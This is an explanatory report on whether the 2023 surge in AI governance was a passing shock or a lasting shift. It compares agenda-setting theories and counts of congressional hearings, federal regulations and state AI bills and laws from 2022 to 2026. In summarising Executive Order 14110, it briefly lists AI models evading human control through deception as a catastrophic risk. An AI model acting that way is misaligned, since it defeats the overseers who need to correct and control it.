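# Was the 2023 surge in AI governance an anomaly or a lasting change?

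## What happened in 2023 and 2024, and what is disputed

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Before 2023 it was mostly a subject for specialists. Then, over about two years, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the G7 group of large democracies all acted on the risks of the most advanced systems, including the risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control over AI. In January 2025 a new US administration began to undo the American measures. People still dispute whether 2023 set a new normal or was a burst of attention that was bound to fade, and those who decide where effort on AI safety should go have had to plan without knowing the answer.

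### From ChatGPT to the EU AI Act

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. World leaders had talked little about AI before then. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the term in G7 documents to a 1982 address by the French president François Mitterrand, after which it almost disappeared until 2016. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, and 58 percent of US adults had heard of ChatGPT, according to a Pew poll that Kraus cites.

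Two open letters followed that spring. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people have signed it, but no leading lab paused. The second letter, dated 30 May, asked for much less and had more prominent signatories. Its single sentence said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders did not sign, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did, as did Geoffrey Hinton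 and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

On 16 May 2023, between the two letters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). He also supported licensing requirements, which researchers at the think tank CNAS (2023) highlighted the next day. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators who backed the idea of a federal AI agency, three Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham.

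*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, shows real bipartisan interest in AI generally, but it is weak evidence of agreement about catastrophic risk. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". The Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT, and said that Congress had already failed to act in time on social media. The harms he listed were disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and he called mass job loss the "biggest nightmare".

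President Joe Biden's administration began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made in July 2023. The commitments included security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and spending on cybersecurity, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). There was no penalty for breaking them. Ben Buchanan, then the White House's AI adviser, has said that the G7 "built heavily upon" them in its code of conduct for AI developers, issued later that year.

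Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). The actions fell into eight areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Catastrophic risk came mainly under safety and security.

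The part that mattered most to AI developers was a duty to report. It applied to what the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls a "dual-use foundation model": a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
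- automating powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they would protect the finished model from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The rule did not let the government deny a company permission to build or release anything. It also had little immediate effect. Harris and Jaikaran cite estimates that no existing model had crossed the general threshold, though GPT-4 was just under it.

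Two days after the signing, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The UK government (2023) announced an agreement among 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It located these risks at the "frontier", meaning mainly highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Which models qualify therefore changes over time, and GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, no longer is one. The declaration was not binding. Its signatories promised to cooperate and meet again, and they supported a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation,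 language that would also have been unremarkable in 2025.

The summit produced a new type of public body. The British government told the UK Parliament that it had launched "the world's first AI Safety Institute", to test advanced models and study their safety. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given 100 million pounds earlier in the year. The United States set up its own institute in November 2023. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for others, and by fall 2024 an international network also included Australia, France and the European Union. These institutes test models and advise governments, so their influence depends on whether companies give them access and governments take their advice.

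The European Union went furthest by passing a statute, the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and negotiators were still deciding whether to regulate general-purpose models when the 2023 surge came. France had proposed regulating them, but eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. Kraus connects this reversal with the rise of the French AI company Mistral. The rules survived in the final text. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August, with its duties phased in over several years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) dates the first prohibitions to February 2025 and the obligations on general-purpose models to August 2025. Washington was withdrawing its own rules during the same months.

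### The reversal

The first large setback came before the US election, in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier models. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through section 2(ggg) of another order, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. A follow-up order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the old one. In February, the Paris summit, which continued the Bletchley series, shifted the emphasis from safety to economic opportunity, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration. Both countries kept their safety institutes but renamed them. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the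 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Catastrophic risk became an issue in US politics again in 2026. This time, people were alarmed by new models' capabilities, especially hacking, and they included officials in the same administration that had revoked Biden's order.

### Orders, statutes and preemption

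Trump could cancel the order in a day because a president can generally revoke an earlier president's executive order. An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. It has the force of law only where it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). The reporting duty in Biden's order, for example, drew on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defense. An order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes a policy that changed repeatedly between administrations. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy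 in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009.

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, is much harder to get. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes the usual route. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention. If the committee approves a bill, party leaders must still schedule time to debate it. The House can pass a bill by simple majority under most of the special rules its leaders set. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the members, or 60 votes, so a minority can block nearly any bill. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president may then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.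 Bills that have not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends must start again.

The number of AI bills that members introduce is therefore a measure of attention and a poor guide to how much law will result. The obstacles to passing a statute also make it hard to repeal, since repeal normally requires another statute.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes two ways this happens. Congress can write the override expressly into a statute, or courts can infer it because federal rules already fill the field or a state law conflicts with them. The doctrine became central to AI policy in 2025, when states kept legislating on AI after the federal government had turned away from doing so. That year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation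 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress then declined to include a similar measure in the annual defense bill, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts.

Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025, but a president generally cannot preempt state law alone, as Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. The order could still direct the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and tell agencies to look for grants they might withhold. Bullock thought the threat to grants was more powerful than the lawsuits, mainly in smaller states that need the money.

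### Which year was the exception?

One view is that 2023 was the anomaly. A startling product appeared, famous people signed letters, politicians reacted, and then attention drifted back toward its earlier level. The other view is that AI had become a permanent subject of government, and that 2025 was the anomaly because one election result hid this for a while in one capital.

There is evidence for both sides, and part of the dispute seems to be about what to count. In August 2025, Kraus listed new laws in California, Texas and Utah and continuing joint tests by the safety institutes, but judged such efforts "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". Stanford HAI, reviewing all of 2025, found that state legislatures had passed a record number of AI-related bills. The two also differ over what appears to be the same document, the G7 leaders' AI statement of June 2025. Kraus searched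 it for the word "safety" and did not find it, while Stanford HAI's timeline for that month lists a commitment by G7 leaders to coordinate on AI safety.

AI safety strategists have the most at stake. They work at funders, think tanks and research groups, and choose which projects get money and staff. Some critics say they mistook a temporary surge for a lasting trend. Others say their push for regulation helped provoke the backlash. Policy scholars use the older idea of a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide and make change possible. Such windows normally close, so on this view a year like 2025 needs less explanation.

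The answer mainly affects how to divide effort between policy work and technical research, which tries to make AI systems themselves safer, but either answer could support more than one choice. If 2023 was an anomaly, a funder might move money into technical research, which can continue without a receptive Congress. The same funder might equally decide to keep a few people drafting bills, because the next chance to pass a law will be short and whoever has a text ready will shape what passes. If the normal level of attention has risen for good, patient policy work looks better, but so does waiting until more is known about the risks before writing rules into law.

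A second choice is whether to press for binding law or build institutions that can act later. The first two years offer some evidence, which complicates both positions. Executive Order 14110 was quick to produce but lasted less than fifteen months. The American safety institute outlived it but lost its name and part of its purpose. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to make, and it was still coming into application after political opinion had turned against it. That is a point in favor of statutes, but it helps an American strategist only if 60 Senate votes were ever available.

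## What would count as a passing shock or a lasting shift

Both sides accept that the US federal government turned away from AI safety in 2025, but they disagree about what would have happened if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election.

On the *passing shock* reading, attention jumped in 2023 and then fell back towards its earlier level, as it would have under any president. The election at most sped up the decline. Anyone who held this view in 2024 should have expected fewer AI bills and weaker laws in the following years, even under governments that supported AI regulation, and no full recovery once opponents of regulation left office.

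If 2023 was a *lasting shift*, the normal level of attention and lawmaking rose that year and stayed higher, even though some of the initial excitement wore off. The low point after the surge should then be well above any level before ChatGPT, places with no change of government should show little decline, and attention and lawmaking in Washington should recover when its politics change.

On the *recurring shocks* reading, attention depends more on new AI capabilities and incidents than on elections, and its normal level may hardly have changed. Attention fades after each alarm until the next one reopens the policy window. This reading predicts another surge but not its date, so a few quiet years cannot refute it. An alarming event that lawmakers ignored would count against it.

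### Five things that "the moment" can mean

A person can be right that one thing faded after 2023 and wrong about another. People who talk about the 2023 moment may have in mind any of these:

- media and public attention, meaning how much the press covers AI and how many people rank it among the important issues
- bills introduced, which cost a legislator little
- laws enacted
- how strict those laws are, from a duty with penalties down to a commission that writes a report
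- whether the laws concern catastrophic risk, or other harms such as fraud and discrimination

Public attention to an issue often doesn't lead to legislation. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, cites American gun control as an example. Support for stricter laws can jump by up to 20 percent after a mass shooting, but interest generally fades within a month, long before Congress could finish a bill. Universal background checks have polled above 90 percent but have not become federal law.

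Laws can also pass after public attention has peaked. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared Gallup polls with the creation, replacement and abolition of US federal agencies. Public concern and agency activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas, and activity peaked in the following decade in four others. Decades are too coarse to show how long the lag usually is. Still, the record number of AI laws that US states passed in 2025 could be a delayed response to the alarm of 2023, which would be consistent with a passing shock.

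Catastrophic risk was a small part of the debate even at the height of the surge, at least in Sweden. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. The number rose sharply from January 2023. Only 11 focused on long-term risk, which included hypothetical as well as existential dangers. Another 31 focused on immediate risks, such as racial bias in facial recognition, and 32 had no central argument about risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, none of them about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. Interest in catastrophic risk could therefore double or disappear without much change in the total number of pieces about AI.

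Safety strategists care most about strict laws on catastrophic risk. These are also the hardest to count, because a tally of AI laws gives a law that creates a study commission the same weight as one that imposes fines.

### Four theories of the political agenda

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs's classic account of fading attention, divides the life of a public issue into five stages. At first only experts and advocates worry about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, which is briefly enthusiastic about solving it. People then realize what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue enters a long "post-problem" stage. According to Simonpoli's (2023) short guide to the theory, interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the change, others get bored, and a newer issue is usually competing for attention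 by then.

Downs expected issues to keep some of the attention they gained, even though his cycle sounds like a passing shock. Cahn quotes his description of the last stage as a "twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". Downs also wrote that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than those the public has yet to discover. His account combines a large decline with a modest permanent rise and occasional revivals, so it partly fits each of the three readings.

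Downs limited the theory to problems that do not make most people suffer much, that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting, or no longer are. AI in 2023 plausibly met the first two conditions. The third is doubtful because companies keep releasing systems that people find thrilling or frightening.

Peters and Hogwood tested the claim that attention to an issue stays higher after a peak than it was before. They coded 2,071 changes to US federal bodies between 1933 and mid-1982. In policy areas whose peak fell in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They plausibly suggest that once a government runs a program, advocates no longer have to prove that the issue deserves attention, and the program has staff and beneficiaries to defend it.

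The finding supports a lasting shift, though less strongly than the figure suggests. It rests on only five policy areas. The first "decade" in the tables covers less than seven years and the last more than twelve, which inflates the later count relative to the earlier one. Adjusted for length, changes in transportation averaged a little under two a year after their 1960s peak, about the same as in the 1940s and 1950s. The count also treats replacing or abolishing an agency as activity. By that standard, the renaming of the American AI Safety Institute in 2025 was a sign of continued attention, which in a way it was, but it would not reassure someone who supported the institute's original purpose.

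The political scientist John Kingdon asked when governments act, rather than how much people care. His 1984 account, summarized by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, introduced the idea of a policy window. Problems, proposals and politics run in three largely separate streams, and people who have invested in a proposal try to bring the streams together while a window is open. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window can close because the crisis passes, key people leave, the problem seems fixed, or no single proposal emerges. People who miss it, in Kingdon's words, "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

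Kingdon's theory therefore fits recurring shocks best. A new administration can open a policy window as well as close one, so some windows open on a known schedule. The theory's weakness is that it can be made to fit any outcome, since anyone can say that a window was open after a law passes or shut after one fails. DeLeo and colleagues also report complaints that researchers who apply the theory often fail to define or measure its main concepts consistently.

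Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, published in 1993, holds that policy changes little for long periods and then a great deal in a short burst. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* explains the quiet periods by negative feedback, in which pressure from one side provokes opposing pressure from the other. In a burst, feedback turns positive. Leaders talk about an issue because the public seems worried, which worries the public more, so leaders talk about it again. Governments create or rebuild institutions during these bursts, and those institutions can shape policy for decades.

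This theory favors a lasting shift only if the burst built something durable. The EU is the best candidate for this. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts how ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023 and how they revised the AI Act in response. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* points to the resulting separate rules for general-purpose AI and to new institutions that can refine them, but concedes that their value depends on enforcement. Biden's executive order fits the theory less well because it was undone with one signature. Baumgartner and Jones also stress that American policy has several points of entry. Some states led the way on welfare reform, and others copied them until the change was national. It is therefore not unusual for state legislatures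 to be busy while the federal government is uninterested.

Thomas Birkland studies the focusing events that start the process. He defines them, in a passage quoted in the Maricopa chapter, as "sudden and rare events that spark intense media and public attention" because of their size or the harm they reveal. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, says they can open a policy window but work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

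ChatGPT fits Birkland's theory awkwardly. Its release was sudden and drew huge attention, but most of the harm that people discussed in 2023 lay in the future. Unlike a new product, an accident or attack presents politicians with victims and a specific failure to correct. If the theory depends largely on harm, a serious AI incident could produce a stronger response than 2023 did. This again favors the view that shocks recur, but it doesn't indicate how often.

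### The news agenda after ChatGPT

Studies of the press confirm the jump, but most cover too short a period to measure what followed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that a sample of news sites went from an average of 132 AI articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 afterwards. BuzzFeed's coverage roughly tripled, while five Indian sites increased theirs about tenfold. Much of the new coverage was about AI in general, so curiosity about ChatGPT does not explain all of it.

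More coverage of AI did not necessarily mean more alarm. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors. Most of the studies found that reporting on AI had increased strongly, was largely positive and emphasized economics. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT in the Netherlands from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same people repeatedly. The public learned about ChatGPT quickly, but neither the news nor the respondents showed a clear moral panic, meaning a burst of hostile and exaggerated concern. Exposure to the news did not change what people thought ChatGPT would do to society. The Dutch evidence therefore gives little support to the view that 2023 was a panic that had to burn out.

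Lawmakers' thinking about AI may have changed less than news coverage of it did. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research center CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. The study found that the Parliament's narratives about AI, including the belief that coordinated regulation could govern it, stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, and that ChatGPT had little effect on them. Some European support for regulation therefore came before the shock and did not depend on it, so European lawmaking is poor evidence that the shock had lasting effects.

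*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* examined 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage peaked in October and January, around major AI developments, and had gradually declined by mid-2025. Recurring shocks would produce peaks like these, but one year is too short to show whether the low points were falling. None of these studies follows a single measure from before ChatGPT to 2026.

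*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* warned in October 2024 that governments' interest in AI safety might not last. The paper drew on sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation game about the race to build advanced AI, in which players sometimes took strong action on safety early and then drifted towards other goals. This is weak evidence about real governments, because a game reflects its designers' assumptions, but it does show that the passing shock reading predates Trump's election.

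### Why early data cannot separate the readings

Suppose that attention to AI stands at 10 on some index and ChatGPT lifts it to 100. If the whole increase is temporary and halves every six months, attention after *t* months is

10 + 90 × (1/2)^(*t*/6).

After two years, only 5.6 of the extra 90 is left, and the index stands at about 16.

Now suppose that 40 of the extra 90 is permanent and the other 50 halves every six months. After two years, roughly the time between ChatGPT's release and the 2024 election, the index is at 53 and falling towards 50. A hostile government then takes office and subtracts 20, so the index drops to 33 and drifts down to 30. An observer who sees only the fall from 100 will probably call it decay, although the normal level of attention is still five times what it was before the surge and the government is hiding part of it.

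The observer also does not know how quickly attention fades. A purely temporary shock that halves every twelve months, instead of every six, gives almost the same figure after two years.

| Months after the jump | Temporary, halves every 6 months | Temporary, halves every 12 months | 40 permanent, hostile government from month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 33 | 55 | 63 |
| 24 | 16 | 33 | 33 |
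| 36 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 48 | 10 | 16 | 30 |

With perfect monthly data, we could look for the sudden drop when the government changes. But real data are uneven, because legislatures sit for only part of the year and news coverage follows company announcements. Politicians also adjust their positions both before and after an election, so the drop may not be sudden. In the table, the slow decay and the partly permanent rise are only 8 points apart after one year and equal after two, but 14 points apart by the fourth.

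Recurring shocks can resemble a lasting shift. Suppose a shock of 90 arrives every three years, halves every six months, and leaves no permanent increase. Attention falls to about 11 before each new shock, but its average over the cycle is about 31, much the same as the lasting shift under a hostile government, so the two have to be distinguished by their lows. If the shocks come every year instead, each arrives before the last has faded, and the lows settle at about 40. Recurring shocks are then hard to distinguish from a lasting shift, and a strategist could treat them alike until AI progress slowed or the public got used to being alarmed.

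### Which observations would separate them

The best early test is to compare places, because Trump's election changed only one national government. If attention to AI governance fell just as much in countries and US states whose leaders had not changed, the simpler explanation would be that attention was fading on its own. But the election could also have affected those places. States may legislate more because the federal government doesn't, which would make underlying interest look higher than it is. The administration has also opposed foreign AI rules, so it could be partly responsible for a decline abroad.

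A new alarm under the same hostile government would test the passing shock reading, since both rival readings predict a strong response. Choosing between those two would require watching what happened after the alarm died down. No election can change the president before January 2029, but a change would be more informative if it came in a quiet period. If AI governance then recovered without a new alarm, that would point to a lasting shift.

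Even then, public opinion may change in response to policy. Baumgartner and Jones cite a 1995 argument by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien that the public becomes more conservative when policy is too liberal, and vice versa. If AI follows this pattern, deregulation would itself increase demand for rules, and some of what looked like lasting demand hidden by a deregulating government would actually be a reaction to that government.

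The table applies the three readings to the five measures and to these tests.

| What to observe | Passing shock | Lasting shift | Recurring shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media and public attention | Falls towards its level before ChatGPT | Falls partway, then holds well above that level | Rises with each alarm and sinks in between |
| Bills introduced | Decline over several sessions in most places | Stay far above 2022 levels, even in quiet years | Cluster after alarms |
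| Laws enacted | Peak late, as bills from the surge pass, then decline | Continue at a higher rate | Arrive in batches |
| Strictness | Lawmakers repeal, delay or neglect duties | Duties survive and lawmakers add to them | Tightens after alarms, then stalls or slips |
| Catastrophic risk | Drops out of new laws | Keeps a regular place in new laws | Returns when a capability or incident frightens people |
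| Places with no change of government | Decline at a similar speed | Decline little | Rise and fall with AI events |
| A new alarm under a hostile government | Brings a weak response | Brings a strong response from a higher starting point | Brings a strong response that fades |
| A friendlier government in a quiet period | Brings little recovery | Brings recovery | Brings little recovery until the next alarm |

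## Bills, laws, hearings and regulations counted, 2022 to 2026

In 2025, Congress heard from more than five times as many AI witnesses as in 2022, and state legislatures introduced and passed more AI bills than in any earlier year. Lawmakers' interest clearly outlasted the first excitement after ChatGPT's release. It is much harder to tell from the counts whether they regulated AI more strictly, partly because the totals include measures that repeal AI rules as well as ones that impose them.

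### Witnesses before Congress

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the institute's yearly AI Index, counts the people who testified at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The chapter doesn't give the 2024 figure, which would help show whether the decline began before Trump's election.

Taking 2022 as the starting level, the share of the 2023 jump that remained in 2025 was

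(102 − 18) / (131 − 18) = 84 / 113 ≈ 74%.

With a six-month half-life, about 6 percent of the jump would have remained in 2025, for a total of 25 witnesses. With a twelve-month half-life, a quarter would have remained, for a total of 46. For decay alone to explain 102 witnesses, the half-life would have to be about 56 months, which is slow enough that anyone planning two or three years ahead could treat the attention as permanent.

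The calculation uses only three individual years, so a few hearings with many witnesses could change it. It also measures interest in AI, not support for regulating it. The Congress that heard those 102 witnesses also considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Between 2017 and 2025, the largest groups of witnesses spoke on general AI governance (113) and on national security and defense (74). These subject headings suggest that the hearings were not mainly about catastrophic risk.

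Industry's share of witnesses also rose, from 13 percent in the 115th Congress (2017–2018) to 27 percent in the 118th (2023–2024) and 37 percent in the 119th, which began in January 2025. If those shares held in each year, about 35 industry witnesses testified in 2023 and 38 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of academics fell from about 33 to 15 and the number of government officials from about 20 to 10, which accounts for nearly all of the overall decline in witnesses. Among witnesses from outside industry, roughly 60 percent of the 2023 jump remained in 2025.

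Stanford HAI connects the change with the companies' role in AI development. The companies build most frontier models, so they have technical knowledge that committees want, and they may also be working harder to shape policy. A committee that hears mostly from companies is still paying attention to AI, but safety advocates have less reason to welcome that attention.

### Federal regulations

Federal agencies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), the previous edition of the same chapter. The number of agencies involved doubled from 21 to 42. The 2026 edition counts 58 regulations for 2025, so the change of president had no visible effect on the total.

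But Stanford HAI includes executive orders in this count regardless of what they do, so an administration can raise the count by repealing rules. The Executive Office of the President accounted for 28 of the 58 regulations in 2025. Stanford HAI's examples include the order that replaced Biden's AI policy, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, and orders promoting AI in schools and exports of American AI. They also include a rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, which the Biden administration published in its last week and the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

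The series is therefore good evidence that the White House remained interested in AI after January 2025, but it doesn't show that federal restrictions on AI developers survived. The most important restriction, the reporting duty, did not survive.

### State bills and laws

Most of the growth since 2023 has been in the states. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted under 200 state AI bills in 2023 on its tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, bills grew by 91 percent and laws by 45 percent, so the share of bills that passed fell from 16 to 12 percent. That is not unusual, since on average fewer than 15 percent of state bills on any subject become law.

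*Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, from CAID at the University of Denver, separates "core" AI bills, which are mainly about AI, from "adjacent" ones, which involve AI as a tool in another subject such as health care. State legislators introduced 64 core bills in 2022, 328 in 2023 and 657 in 2025. The 2025 count was twice the 2023 count, whereas it should have been lower if 2023 had been a spike.

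The two trackers differ on how the number of state bills changed before 2025. CAID calls the 2025 figure "nearly double the previous peak", which would mean little or no growth in 2024. By MultiState's count, bills more than tripled that year. CAID also counts more core bills in 2023 than MultiState counts AI bills of any kind.

The number of state AI laws grew more slowly in 2025. Stanford HAI's two editions give 49 in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. These laws alone could be a delayed response to a passing shock, but that doesn't explain the bills well. Legislators can introduce a bill within weeks of becoming interested in a subject, and they introduced far more AI bills in the third year after ChatGPT than in the first. The bill counts still don't show whether this is a lasting shift or a response to recurring shocks, because there has been no long quiet period since 2022.

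### A mixed picture in 2026

By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, more than in all of 2025, according to a copy of MultiState's tracking page on Longterm Wiki (2026). The latest total comes from a different tracker, run by the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). *AI Regulation in 2026*, a blogger's annual review from late November (Niparko, 2026), cites NCSL figures of 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted.

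By one count, states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports both comparisons, using figures from the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU).

Brennen suspects that federal threats to override state AI laws deterred some states. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they were unlikely to pass AI laws in 2026. They could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Texas alone enacted 12 AI laws in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, which equals the difference between NYU's two midyear totals. The match is partly luck because the two trackers use different rules, but a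 like-for-like comparison would probably show little decline in the number of laws.

NYU counted another 38 laws in the second half of 2025. If the second half of 2026 was similar, the year's total would be near 147, somewhat below the 159 of 2025. NCSL, however, counted 280. Its November figure is 171 higher than NYU's July figure, and it is very unlikely that so many laws passed in between, when most legislatures were out of session. The two organizations must be counting different things, so the 280 does not show that the number of laws nearly doubled from the year before.

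The main series are below. A dash means that the source gives no figure for that year.

| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings (Stanford HAI) | 18 | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| Federal AI regulations, including executive orders (Stanford HAI, two editions) | – | 25 | 59 | 58 | – |
| State AI bills, broad definition (MultiState) | – | under 200 | 634 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
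| State bills mainly about AI (CAID) | 64 | 328 | – | 657 | – |
| State AI laws (Stanford HAI, two editions) | – | 49 | 131 | 150 | – |
| State AI laws (MultiState) | – | – | 99 | 144 | – |
| State AI laws, without data-center laws (NYU, in Brennen) | – | – | – | 159 | 109 by 1 July |

### How trackers define an AI bill

Published totals of state AI laws for 2025 range from 20 to 159. The lowest is from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, whose *The State of State AI* covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It counts 210 such bills, 20 of which had passed. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, had counted 73 laws by late October. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the year's total at roughly 100.

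The high figures come from wider definitions. MultiState includes bills that set up study committees, budget items that encourage investment in AI, and legislation on self-driving cars and facial recognition. Stanford HAI searches the text of enacted laws for the phrase "artificial intelligence". This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it misses laws that use only other terms, such as "automated decision systems", and can include laws that mention AI only in passing. Stanford HAI acknowledges that it probably captures only part of what states do. NYU counts data-center laws separately, and including them would bring its 2025 total to 196.

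In March 2026, two trackers' counts of state AI bills differed by a factor of almost two. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites over 800 bills from NCSL's tracker, while MultiState counted 1,561 that month. The counts differ possibly because many states let bills carry over from the first year of a two-year session to the second, and a tracker can either count those bills again or leave them out.

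The direction of change depends much less on these choices. MultiState's count of bills rose at least sixfold between 2023 and 2025. NCSL's narrower category of bills about private-sector AI went from 86 to 589, nearly sevenfold, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). CAID's count grew the most slowly, and it doubled. When comparing two years, using the same tracker for both therefore matters more than which tracker it is.

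People also cite bills or laws depending on which count suits their argument. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 state bills. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that states had enacted only 136 of the 1,136 bills in an earlier MultiState count. The larger number helped Sacks argue for preemption, and the smaller one helped the institute argue against the administration's case. Neither count measures how many laws a given AI company has to obey, which is the burden a patchwork of state rules would place on it.

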